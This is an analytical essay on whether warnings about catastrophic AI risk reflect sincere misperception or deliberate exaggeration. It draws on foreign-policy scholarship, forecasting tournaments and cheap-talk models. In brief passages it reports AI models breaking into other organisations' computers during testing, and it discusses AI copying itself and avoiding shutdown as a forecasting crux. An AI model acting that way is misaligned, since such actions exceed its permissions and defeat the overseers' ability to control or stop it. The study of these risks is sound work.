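# Sincere Misperception and Deliberate Exaggeration in Warnings about AI Risk

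## What threat inflation means and how the question arises for AI risk

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants. Most research on it comes from political science and concerns American foreign policy, such as warnings about Soviet missiles and Iraq's supposed weapons. Writers on technology policy have since borrowed the term, and some now apply it to warnings that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

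When a warning proves too strong, the speaker may have sincerely misjudged the danger, or may have known it was smaller and overstated it to win support. The words can be the same in both cases, and scholars who study a single episode for years still disagree about which it was. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), by the political scientists Thrall and Cramer, collects rival accounts of why the Bush administration overstated the danger from Iraq. Some scholars saw intentional and self-serving exaggeration. Others thought the administration was sincere but led by ideology or misled by ordinary shortcuts in reasoning. A few blamed heightened fear and unavoidable intelligence failures almost entirely.

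If officials misperceive a danger, better intelligence and a check on known biases should help. These remedies won't work if officials already know the truth and mislead the public anyway. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Friedman suspects that scholars prefer to explain threat inflation as misperception partly because the remedies for it threaten nobody important.

### Three definitions

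Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to arouse concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The definition does not depend on the speaker's beliefs, so an official who campaigns on a nonexistent danger inflates the threat whether or not the official believes in it. Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including some contributors to their own book, find the definition imperfect.

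Friedman defines threat inflation by its effect, without requiring elites or an attempt. For him it is "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger", and it need not involve lying. His example is a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire who hears a warning about avalanches, illustrated with stories of heliskiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story may be true, but the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Friedman's definition covers both a shopkeeper who knows the slope is safe and tells the stories to sell avalanche gear, deceiving the skier without lying, and a nervous parent who tells the same stories and believes everything they imply.

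In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025), a former White House and State Department official, uses "threat inflation" much more narrowly, to mean knowingly exaggerating a danger in order to persuade. She uses "threat emphasis" for cases where someone sincerely believes a threat is massive and appeals to fear so that people will act. She classes most politicians who warn about climate change under emphasis, but expects to find plenty of both on China. She treats misperception as a third phenomenon, and admits that inflation and emphasis are "hard to parse without knowing an actor's intentions".

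Thrall and Cramer compare the warning with the evidence, while Rosenberg compares it with what the speaker thinks. Her distinction is essential for judging a person's honesty, but using it to define threat inflation excludes sincere error as a cause before anyone has investigated. The broad definition covers any overstatement, so it leaves the cause open.

### Evidence, belief and message

The definitions become easier to compare once three quantities are kept apart. Let *E* be the probability of harm that the evidence supports, *B* the probability that the speaker believes, and *A* the probability that the speaker leads the audience to believe. The gap between evidence and belief, *B* − *E*, is misperception. The gap between belief and message, *A* − *B*, is deception. The total overstatement is their sum:

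*A* − *E* = (*B* − *E*) + (*A* − *B*)

Suppose the evidence supports a 5 percent probability that a town's dam will fail within ten years, and an engineer warns the town that it may fail in that time. The engineer could believe the probability is 5 percent or some other figure, and the warning could match that belief or differ from it.

| Case | Evidence *E* | Belief *B* | Message *A* | Misperception *B* − *E* | Deception *A* − *B* | Total *A* − *E* |
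|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 5 | 20 | 20 | +15 | 0 | +15 |
| Deliberate exaggeration | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 | +15 | +15 |
| Mistake and exaggeration together | 5 | 10 | 20 | +5 | +10 | +15 |
| Alarmed, but toning it down | 5 | 20 | 10 | +15 | −10 | +5 |
| Complacent, but talking it up | 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

The townspeople hear "20 percent" whether the warning is an honest mistake, a deliberate exaggeration or a mixture of the two, so they can't tell which it is. An inspector who later established that the right figure was 5 percent would know the size of the overstatement, but not how much of it came from error and how much from deceit. Showing that a warning was wrong, even badly wrong, therefore does not show that anyone was dishonest.

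The gaps can also run in opposite directions. An engineer who privately fears a one-in-five chance of failure, but says one in ten so as not to sound hysterical, still overstates the danger relative to the evidence. This is threat inflation by Thrall and Cramer's test but not by Rosenberg's, since the engineer has said less than he believes. The complacent engineer thinks the risk is 2 percent but says 5 to secure a repair budget. He is inflating the threat by Rosenberg's test but not by Thrall and Cramer's, because the figure he gives the town is correct even though he meant to mislead it.

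The table simplifies real cases. People seldom think of a danger as a single number, and evidence usually supports a range. An audience can also come away more frightened than the speaker intended, because the speaker chose a careless phrase or a headline writer exaggerated the warning. The resulting gap is not deception, so *A* has to mean what the speaker intends to convey.

### Four families of explanation

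Thrall and Cramer group foreign policy scholars' explanations for inflated threats into four broad types, according to where the inflation begins. Realists attribute it to uncertainty. They argue that leaders prepare for the worst because they cannot know a rival's intentions, and that what looks like exaggeration in hindsight was often plausible at the time. Psychological accounts attribute it to cognitive and emotional biases in how people process information. Domestic-political accounts start from incentives, since a threat may win votes for a politician or funding for an agency. Constructivists look to national identity and shared norms, which shape what a whole society finds threatening.

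Psychologists and constructivists mostly explain why belief departs from the evidence, while the domestic-political school mostly explains why the message departs from belief. Realists doubt that anyone at the time could have judged what the evidence supported precisely enough to call a frightening estimate unreasonable. This classification is approximate, because some realists also excuse a certain amount of spin, a gap between belief and message, as necessary to mobilise the public, and most scholars of every school accept that several causes work at once.

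Scholars disagree about how much each cause contributes to threat inflation. Michael Cohen and Micah Zenko blamed overblown threats on electoral politics, bureaucratic interests and feedback loops. Dyson and Pressman (2012) objected that this underplayed the central role of psychology. Cramer's 2002 thesis, *National security panics*, had directly tested such explanations on American overestimates of foreign threats in 1950, 1960 and 1980. Domestic politics best explained each case, though genuine uncertainty also contributed significantly in 1950. Friedman goes further and sees purposeful misleading, driven by organised interests, as the main reason nations misjudge threats.

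### The catastrophic AI risk claim

The term "threat inflation" spread from foreign policy to technology before anyone applied it to AI. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, used Cramer and Thrall's definition to criticize alarm about cybersecurity, online privacy and children's safety on the internet. He described the inflated rhetoric as "empirically false or at least greatly blown out of proportion". He could answer some of these fears with data, such as falling rates of youth murder, robbery and assault in response to fears that new media were corrupting the young. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, made the same charge against warnings of human extinction from AI. They oppose stringent regulation because they fear it will stifle useful innovation, but they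 grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue levelheadedly.

The claim in dispute is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. This could happen through misuse, such as someone building a pathogen with an AI system's help, or through loss of control, which is the more contested route. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Losing control for good could lead to extinction, or it could leave people alive but permanently marginal.

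The word "substantial" covers a wide range of estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put humanity's chance of survival at zero, as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues record. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, estimated a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Many warnings give no number. The best known of these is a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and someone who thinks it is 50 percent could both sign it sincerely, so it is hard to show that any signatory overstated a private belief.

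The people who make the claim have very different roles. Some are campaigners, such as Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Others are scientists in universities and industry. The science magazine Undark reported that hundreds of the 2023 signatories identified themselves as "AI Scientists". Company staff have grown more vocal. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them petitioned the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although a person can want a slower pace without expecting catastrophe. Company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the 2023 sentence while building the technology it warns about.

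Critics who agree that the claim is overstated disagree about why. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls it a speculative hypothesis "rather than a demonstrated probability" and says a financial bubble has amplified it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, sees a business tactic. He argues that twentieth-century companies sowed doubt about unwelcome science, whereas AI companies flood public debate with hypothetical future dangers. Coxon disputed this kind of explanation on leaving Anthropic, writing in a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted that "This is not a marketing stunt" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone.

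### The missing baseline

Foreign policy scholars can often establish at least whether a warning was too strong. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a Soviet lead in missiles, but the United States was actually ahead, as a Cato Institute history of threat inflation recounts. Missiles can be counted, while catastrophic AI risk has no comparable measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts guided, finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would develop into a loss of control. Expert opinion on the likelihood ranges from implausible to sufficiently likely to take seriously, according to a February summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other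 organisations' computers during testing. In September, Veiga still found no widely accepted estimate of when a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely one is.

Waiting will not help much either. If the decade ended in extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts, and a safe decade would do little to separate them. Under Coxon's estimate of 10 percent over ten years, the probability of a safe decade is 0.90. Under a sceptic's estimate of 1 percent, it is 0.99. A safe decade would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, and an observer who began evenly split between the two would end at about 52 to 48 in the sceptic's favour. Even that small update would be doubtful if the warnings had prompted better safeguards in the meantime.

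Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives a more detailed definition than Thrall and Cramer's, but it only partly escapes the difficulty. He accepts that threats are normally ambiguous and names four marks of inflation, any one of which is enough. The first is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. He thought the administration's claims about Iraq fell well outside that range. For AI, the range is so wide that few claims short of certainty clearly fall outside it, and disinterested experts are hard to find because many of the people who know the systems best either build them or campaign against them. The other three marks are worst-case assertions across a series of unrelated questions, double standards in weighing evidence, and circular arguments. AI warnings can be checked for these without knowing the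 true risk, but finding them doesn't show that an exaggeration is deliberate, because a sincere believer can also reason badly.

So the word "inflated" is contested when applied to AI risk. Critics who use it and campaigners who reject it have both already taken a position on *E*. The gap between belief and message, however, does not involve *E*. A historian with access to a chief executive's private letters could establish whether the executive believed a public warning of extinction without learning how large the danger was.

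## How people come to overestimate a danger sincerely

Sincere overestimates usually begin with evidence that fits more than one explanation. Suppose a government sees a neighbour move troops toward the border. The troops may be there to train, to deter an attack or to launch one, and officials can't tell which. Officials who already distrust the neighbour tend to read the movement as preparation for an attack, and then count it as further evidence that they were right to distrust it.

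Suppose the officials begin with a 20 percent probability that the neighbour plans to attack, or odds of 1 to 4. If peaceful neighbours move troops just as often as aggressive ones, seeing troops move should not change the odds. But officials who assume that an aggressor is twice as likely to move troops will double the odds with each sighting. After three sightings, the odds are 8 to 4, and the estimate has risen from 20 percent to 67 percent.

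### Existing beliefs, hostile motives and vivid analogies

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this process in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). His first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, and do so more when the information is ambiguous or their confidence is high. He drew partly on an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who showed people trick playing cards, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. In Jervis's diplomatic example, most European statesmen believed for at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War that Bismarck had aggressive plans, when his main goal was to protect the status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war.

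People also tend to explain a harmful act by the other side's motives. Jervis observed that a government harmed or threatened by another state's action tends to believe that the harm was intended. It overlooks the possibility that the other state acted out of fear, partly because it assumes that its own peaceful intentions are obvious. Before the First World War, permanent officials in the British Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness. Sanderson, a former head of the office, suggested that to foreigners the British Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", but he persuaded few of his compatriots. Even hindsight may not correct the habit. Jervis later wrote in *War and Misperception* that decision-makers surprised by unwelcome behaviour usually conclude that they misread the other state's motives rather than its situation.

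People often use an analogy to interpret a situation before anyone has analysed it. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought first of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Anthony Eden had left the British government in the 1930s over views that later proved right, and Jervis thought this probably made him quicker to see a new Hitler in opponents such as Egypt's President Nasser. Hitler's career made people readier to see later leaders as unlimited aggressors, although it did not change the probability that any of them was one.

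Jervis expected leaders to be influenced most by recent events and by events they had taken part in. This is close to what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named availability in 1973, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named a different error, probability neglect, in which people who find an outcome frightening concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. The journalist Ron Suskind reported an example from late 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. The response would then be the same whether the chance was 1 percent or 50.

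Groups can entrench an error that one member alone might have corrected. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for cases where members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. One of his cases was the naval command in Hawaii before Pearl Harbor, whose officers reassured one another that an attack was unlikely. To counter uniform advice, Jervis recommended devil's advocates, preferably people who actually believed the unpopular view and had a stake in it.

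None of this shows that bias caused any particular scare. Cramer, for example, studied three American panics and found that domestic politics explained them better than psychology did.

### When an overestimate is reasonable

Jervis was reluctant to call every wrong estimate a distortion. Seen with one eye, a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can produce the same image on the retina, and someone who guesses wrong between them has not reasoned badly. He thought such cases were frequent in international politics. He also argued that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted ambiguous evidence to his beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did. A view that later proves wrong may have had at least as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one. An official whose mistaken belief matched the evidence at the time was not misperceiving, as the term is defined here.

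Unequal costs complicate the matter. Let *p* be the probability that a rival is hostile, *F* the cost of preparing needlessly and *M* the cost of being caught unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile when the expected loss from doing nothing is larger:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a surprise attack would do nineteen times as much harm as needless preparation, preparing is justified once the chance of attack reaches 5 percent. A government that prepares at exactly that level of risk will do so needlessly nineteen times in twenty, without having made a mistake. Jervis used similar reasoning to argue that leaders who tend to see others as more hostile than they are would not necessarily gain by correcting the tendency.

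This is a reason to prepare for an attack, but not to believe that one is likely. Jervis noticed that decision-makers often feel they are playing safe when they "believe and act as though" a state whose intentions are unclear were hostile. Someone who puts the chance of war at 5 percent, prepares for it, and then comes to think war is probable has moved from reasonable caution to misperception.

The different sources of error should leave different patterns over time.

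| Source of error | Expected direction | Expected persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce information, reasonably read | Either way across many cases | Shrinks as information arrives |
| Caution about a costly surprise | Policy leans toward alarm, though belief need not | Lasts while the costs stay unequal |
| Fitting evidence to existing beliefs | Toward whatever people already thought | Longest when contrary evidence arrives bit by bit |
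| Reading harm as hostile intent | Toward alarm about rivals | Can feed itself, since defensive steps frighten the rival |
| Analogy and availability | Toward expecting the last disaster again | Until another event displaces the memory |
| Probability neglect | Toward alarm when the outcome is vivid | Survives new estimates of the probability |
| Groupthink | Toward the group's starting view | Until outsiders or dissenters gain influence |

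Most of these mechanisms can also make people underestimate a danger. Jervis attributed the mild British and French reaction to Hitler partly to an analogy with 1914. Many people believed that misunderstanding had caused that war and that conciliatory diplomacy could have prevented it. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, though it was equally consistent with the invasion that followed. Jervis did think that governments wrongly suspect others more often than they wrongly trust them, but he offered this as an impression from history, not a count.

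### The tournament and the adversarial collaboration

Errors last longest where nobody finds out who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to work around this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various global disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

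The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for questions resolving after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring, as Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored higher the more accurate those predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A population below 5,000 counted as extinction. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

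Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, despite financial incentives to persuade others. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One found written exchanges too slow for such complicated questions, and another thought team identities had encouraged stubbornness.

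*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued in writing, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

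| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median forecast in each group was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar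 group would find by 2030 that AI could do such things as copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

This kind of stubbornness is common among scholars. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34 percent of participants in adversarial collaborations across research said beliefs had shifted, while 24 percent said they had not and 41 percent said it was complicated.

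### Proposed explanations for belief and disbelief

The simplest proposed bias in the experts' estimates is selection. People who already worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to study it, so the specialists on a panel may have been worried before they became experts. The tournament's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. About 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. Over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader of the results guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, but the institute had not measured participants' personalities.

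Deference to a few influential thinkers could also make many estimates less independent than they look. The evidence is indirect. A highly informative crux for both groups in the 2023 project was whether their own peers would change their minds. Deference would produce this result, but so would sensible respect for well-informed colleagues. Hadshar raises the possibility that superforecasters are less prone to groupthink than experts, but notes that they too are a small social group who have spent much time discussing forecasts with one another.

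The concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps, in which small errors can compound. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, reached a well-known estimate of about 14 percent by multiplying the probabilities of four premises about AI systems that seek power (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65). Raising each figure by ten percentage points would give 25 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 6 percent. Someone who is slightly overconfident at every step could therefore overestimate the danger, though the estimate could also be too low if the argument leaves out other routes to the same disaster. The concerned group thought safety depended on more steps than disaster did, since avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

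Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's effects on society. Arguments for pessimistic conclusions were only slightly longer than those for optimistic ones, with an average of 5.85 premises compared with 5.47. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The analysis covers the reasoning guests expressed, including unstated premises their arguments needed, and this may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. It also can't show whether relying on longer arguments made anyone's estimate worse.

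Researchers have suggested that sceptics may be biased too. The institute found that sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Jervis thought that people fit contrary evidence into their existing beliefs most easily when it arrives a piece at a time, and that misperception is hardest to correct when they have no concept of what they are facing. If Jervis is right, a sceptic could treat each advance in AI as a minor exception and never revise the overall picture. Nobody has shown that this happened to the tournament's sceptics, and in most fields the assumption of slow change serves forecasters well.

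People should be especially careful when they diagnose a fear they don't share. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, asked some Americans why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and asked others to guess why concerned people did. Guessers who thought the issue dangerous themselves did better than chance, while those who didn't were no more accurate than chance, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones.

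### Who misjudged AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary of the scores, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would achieve gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Across this question and three on tests of language models, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent.

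The assumption of slow change therefore did badly on AI, and the more worried group was less wrong. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, and someone can foresee what AI will be able to do but still misjudge whether it will kill people.

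### Disagreement without an audience

People exaggerate deliberately to persuade an audience. If the experts had been overstating their fears to win public support, their estimates should have fallen toward the sceptics' when they forecast with money at stake among strangers, most of whom they knew only by username. Instead, their estimates stayed several times higher. In 2023, the concerned group still gave a median estimate of 20 percent after eight weeks of questioning by well-informed opponents who were hard to frighten.

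In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. Reciprocal scoring penalised that mistake, so a participant who was inflating only his own forecast would still have had good reason to predict everyone else's correctly. The error therefore suggests that these participants sincerely believed their view was more widely shared than it was. Karger and colleagues suspect that, as the prospect of an embarrassing correction receded, participants searched for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which would be a sincere bias.

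The inference has limits. Reciprocal scoring rewarded participants for accurately predicting other people's answers, but did not directly penalize them for inflating their own. Participants could also expect the institute to publish the group medians, so a determined campaigner might have refused to lower an estimate in order to keep the published figure high. Even honest estimates may be unreliable. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but the tournament had not tested for it.

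## How leaders and interest groups exaggerate a danger on purpose

In the strategic account of threat inflation, a leader or group already favours a policy but can't win enough support for it with the plain facts. The speaker knows things about the danger that the audience can't easily check, and describes it as worse than he believes it is. A president who needs money from a reluctant Congress may gain far more from this kind of exaggeration than a forecaster in an anonymous tournament would.

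### The Truman Doctrine

On 21 February 1947, the British embassy told the US State Department that Britain could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece and Turkey. President Truman and his senior officials agreed within a week that the United States should take over, to keep both countries from falling under Soviet control. They doubted that Congress would pay. Republicans had just won both houses on a promise of tax cuts, and in a poll a year earlier only 36 percent of Americans had approved of financial help for England. Rosenberg's Oxford thesis, *Ideo-Affective Politics and the Construction of U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), uses the archives to trace how the administration tried to win over Congress and the public.

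On 27 February, Secretary of State George Marshall and his deputy, Dean Acheson, briefed congressional leaders at the White House. By Acheson's account, Marshall's opening fell flat, and Acheson rescued the meeting by comparing the moment to the rivalry between Rome and Carthage. The leaders promised their support if Truman put the case to the public just as frankly. In the standard version, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Truman Doctrine* repeats, Senator Arthur Vandenberg advised Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people". Rosenberg notes that this line seems to date from a 1956 book and that Vandenberg's private papers don't mention it, so the most famous evidence of intent in the episode is weak.

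The drafts of Truman's speech are better evidence. Acheson rejected a cautious version and told Joseph Jones, who wrote the replacement, to put in enough "electricity" to shock Congress into acting. The drafts of 4 and 7 March opened with the end of British aid to Greece. By 10 March the speech opened with the gravity of the world situation and described Greece and Turkey as "one phase" of it. George Elsey, a White House aide who supported helping the two countries, objected that there had been "no overt action in the immediate past by the U.S.S.R." to justify an all-out speech. He also feared that it would divide an unprepared public.

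Marshall saw the text in Paris, on his way to negotiate in Moscow. According to the Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014), a chapter from a biography of Marshall, he and the diplomat Charles Bohlen protested that the rhetoric was too strong. Washington replied that Congress would not act without a strong statement, defending the wording by its effect rather than its accuracy, and the two men let the matter drop. Congress approved the aid by large majorities. About thirty years later Clark Clifford, who had sharpened the text as Truman's special counsel, conceded that the rhetoric had perhaps been overheated.

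Yet the officials were alarmed in private too. Marshall warned the congressional leaders that Greece might be the first in a series of crises that could extend Soviet domination to Europe, the Middle East and Asia. He needed to persuade those leaders, so his statement is weak evidence of what he believed. But Navy Secretary James Forrestal wrote in an internal memo that "Russian poison" could cripple Europe, South America and the United States itself. Officials probably believed what they said about Greece, but they exaggerated the scope of the crisis, presenting a problem in two countries as a worldwide contest in which America would support any free people under attack. In 1949, when the communists were winning in China, Acheson did not act as though he believed in a commitment that broad. He explained that military intervention there had been "wholly impossible".

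### Who gains from alarm

Truman was pressing for a new policy, but Friedman's Cato Institute chapter offers a theory of why people also exaggerate dangers year after year to defend old ones. It starts from how policies spread their costs and benefits. Suppose a weapons programme costs 100 million taxpayers $30 each, or $3 billion in all, and brings $20 million to each of 100 firms and towns, or $2 billion in all. The country loses $1 billion. No taxpayer will spend a weekend studying foreign missiles to save $30, but each firm and town has good reason to hire experts, lobby and testify.

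The imbalance is made worse by the fact that hardly anyone outside government has the means to watch foreign missile sites or find out what militants in Waziristan are doing. Most of what the public knows about such dangers therefore comes from agencies whose budgets depend on those dangers, or from analysts tied to those agencies. Reporters rely on the same officials. In the two weeks before Truman's speech, for example, press coverage largely reflected what White House briefers had told journalists. Friedman adds that American government gives opponents so many chances to block a change that its advocates need a sense of crisis to get it through. Even then, alarm rarely works, and he thinks people mostly respond to failure by giving stronger warnings.

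The theory also implies some limits on exaggeration. People inform themselves when the stakes for them are high enough, as young men facing the draft did during the Vietnam War. Agencies competing for the same money may expose each other's exaggerations, though they have less reason to do so when all their budgets are rising. Agencies also won't promote every danger. Friedman suggests that the Coast Guard might hesitate to stress terrorism if fighting it meant giving up harbour patrols.

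Much of this process would work the same way without anyone lying. Friedman observes that people who make a career of studying weapons are more likely than others to believe in using them, and that analysts who avoid questions their funders dislike engage in "selective speech, not necessarily dishonesty". If military contracts go to the analysts who are most sincerely worried, the public will hear an inflated account of the danger from people who believe what they say. Friedman's theory explains well which warnings get money and attention, but his emphasis on deliberate misleading needs separate evidence of what the people giving the warnings believe.

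### What a suspicious audience can learn

It is also odd that exaggeration works, since senators who know that the State Department wants money for Greece should discount what it tells them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when a speaker knows more than a listener and the listener knows the speaker's bias. Such messages are called cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing to send them and the listener can't verify them.

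Suppose the size of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An official knows the exact size, but Congress does not. Congress wants its response to equal the danger, so it wants a response of 0.4 to a danger of 0.4. The official always wants a response 0.1 higher than Congress would want if it knew the size. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted.

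Precise reports soon become worthless. If Congress believed them, an official who saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. Congress would learn to subtract 0.1, the official would then add 0.2, and so on. But a cruder message can survive. Let the official say only whether the danger is below or above some cut-off *c*. Congress responds with the middle of the range it has heard, which is *c*/2 for the lower one and (1 + *c*)/2 for the upper. For the official to have no reason to lie, the response he wants when the danger is exactly at the cut-off, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between those two:

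*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 0.3

So the official can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and Congress responds with 0.15 or 0.65. An official who sees a danger of 0.25 would like a response of 0.35. He can only raise the response by saying "above 0.3", but 0.65 is further from what he wants than 0.15 is, so he tells the truth.

A third message is not possible. The same reasoning applies at every cut-off, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small *w* is. Dean (2017) derives the general rule in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, using an example in which the listener, rather than the speaker, wants more: *n* messages are possible only if 2 × bias × *n*(*n* − 1) is less than 1.

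| Official's bias | Most messages that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells Congress nothing |

Even when informative messages are possible, there is always another stable outcome in which the official babbles and Congress ignores him.

In this model, the official's bias makes his warnings less precise, but it doesn't fool Congress. Congress hears the alarming message 70 percent of the time, and its average response is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which equals the average danger. The official doesn't benefit either. His average loss is about 0.04, and it would be only 0.01 if he could commit to reporting the exact truth. Without that commitment, Congress wouldn't trust an exact report, because it knows he would be tempted to exaggerate.

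An official who sees a danger of 0.35 cannot credibly report it as "moderate", so he must use the same words as one who sees 0.95. If everyone in Washington calls their problem a grave crisis, and everyone discounts the phrase, an official may need to use it to give Congress an accurate impression, even though the phrase taken literally overstates the danger.

### Credulous listeners and the cost of lying

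Real audiences include people who take officials at their word. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) added such listeners to the model in *Naive audience and communication bias*. When the danger has no upper limit, the speaker overstates it by the bias divided by the share of listeners who are credulous. With a bias of 0.1, he overstates the danger by 0.2 if half the audience is credulous, and by 0.5 if only a fifth is.

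A speaker exaggerates more when fewer of his listeners believe him. Sceptical listeners subtract whatever he usually adds, which tempts him to add more, and only the prospect of believers overreacting restrains him. He wants believers to respond 0.1 too strongly, so a response that is 0.5 too strong is worse for him, but this matters less when there are few of them. The sceptics end up with the right answer and the believers are deceived. Averaged over both groups, the response is 0.1 too high, as the speaker wanted, whatever the share of believers. If the scale has an upper limit, however, reports of the worst dangers bunch together near the top, and even the sceptics can no longer tell those dangers apart.

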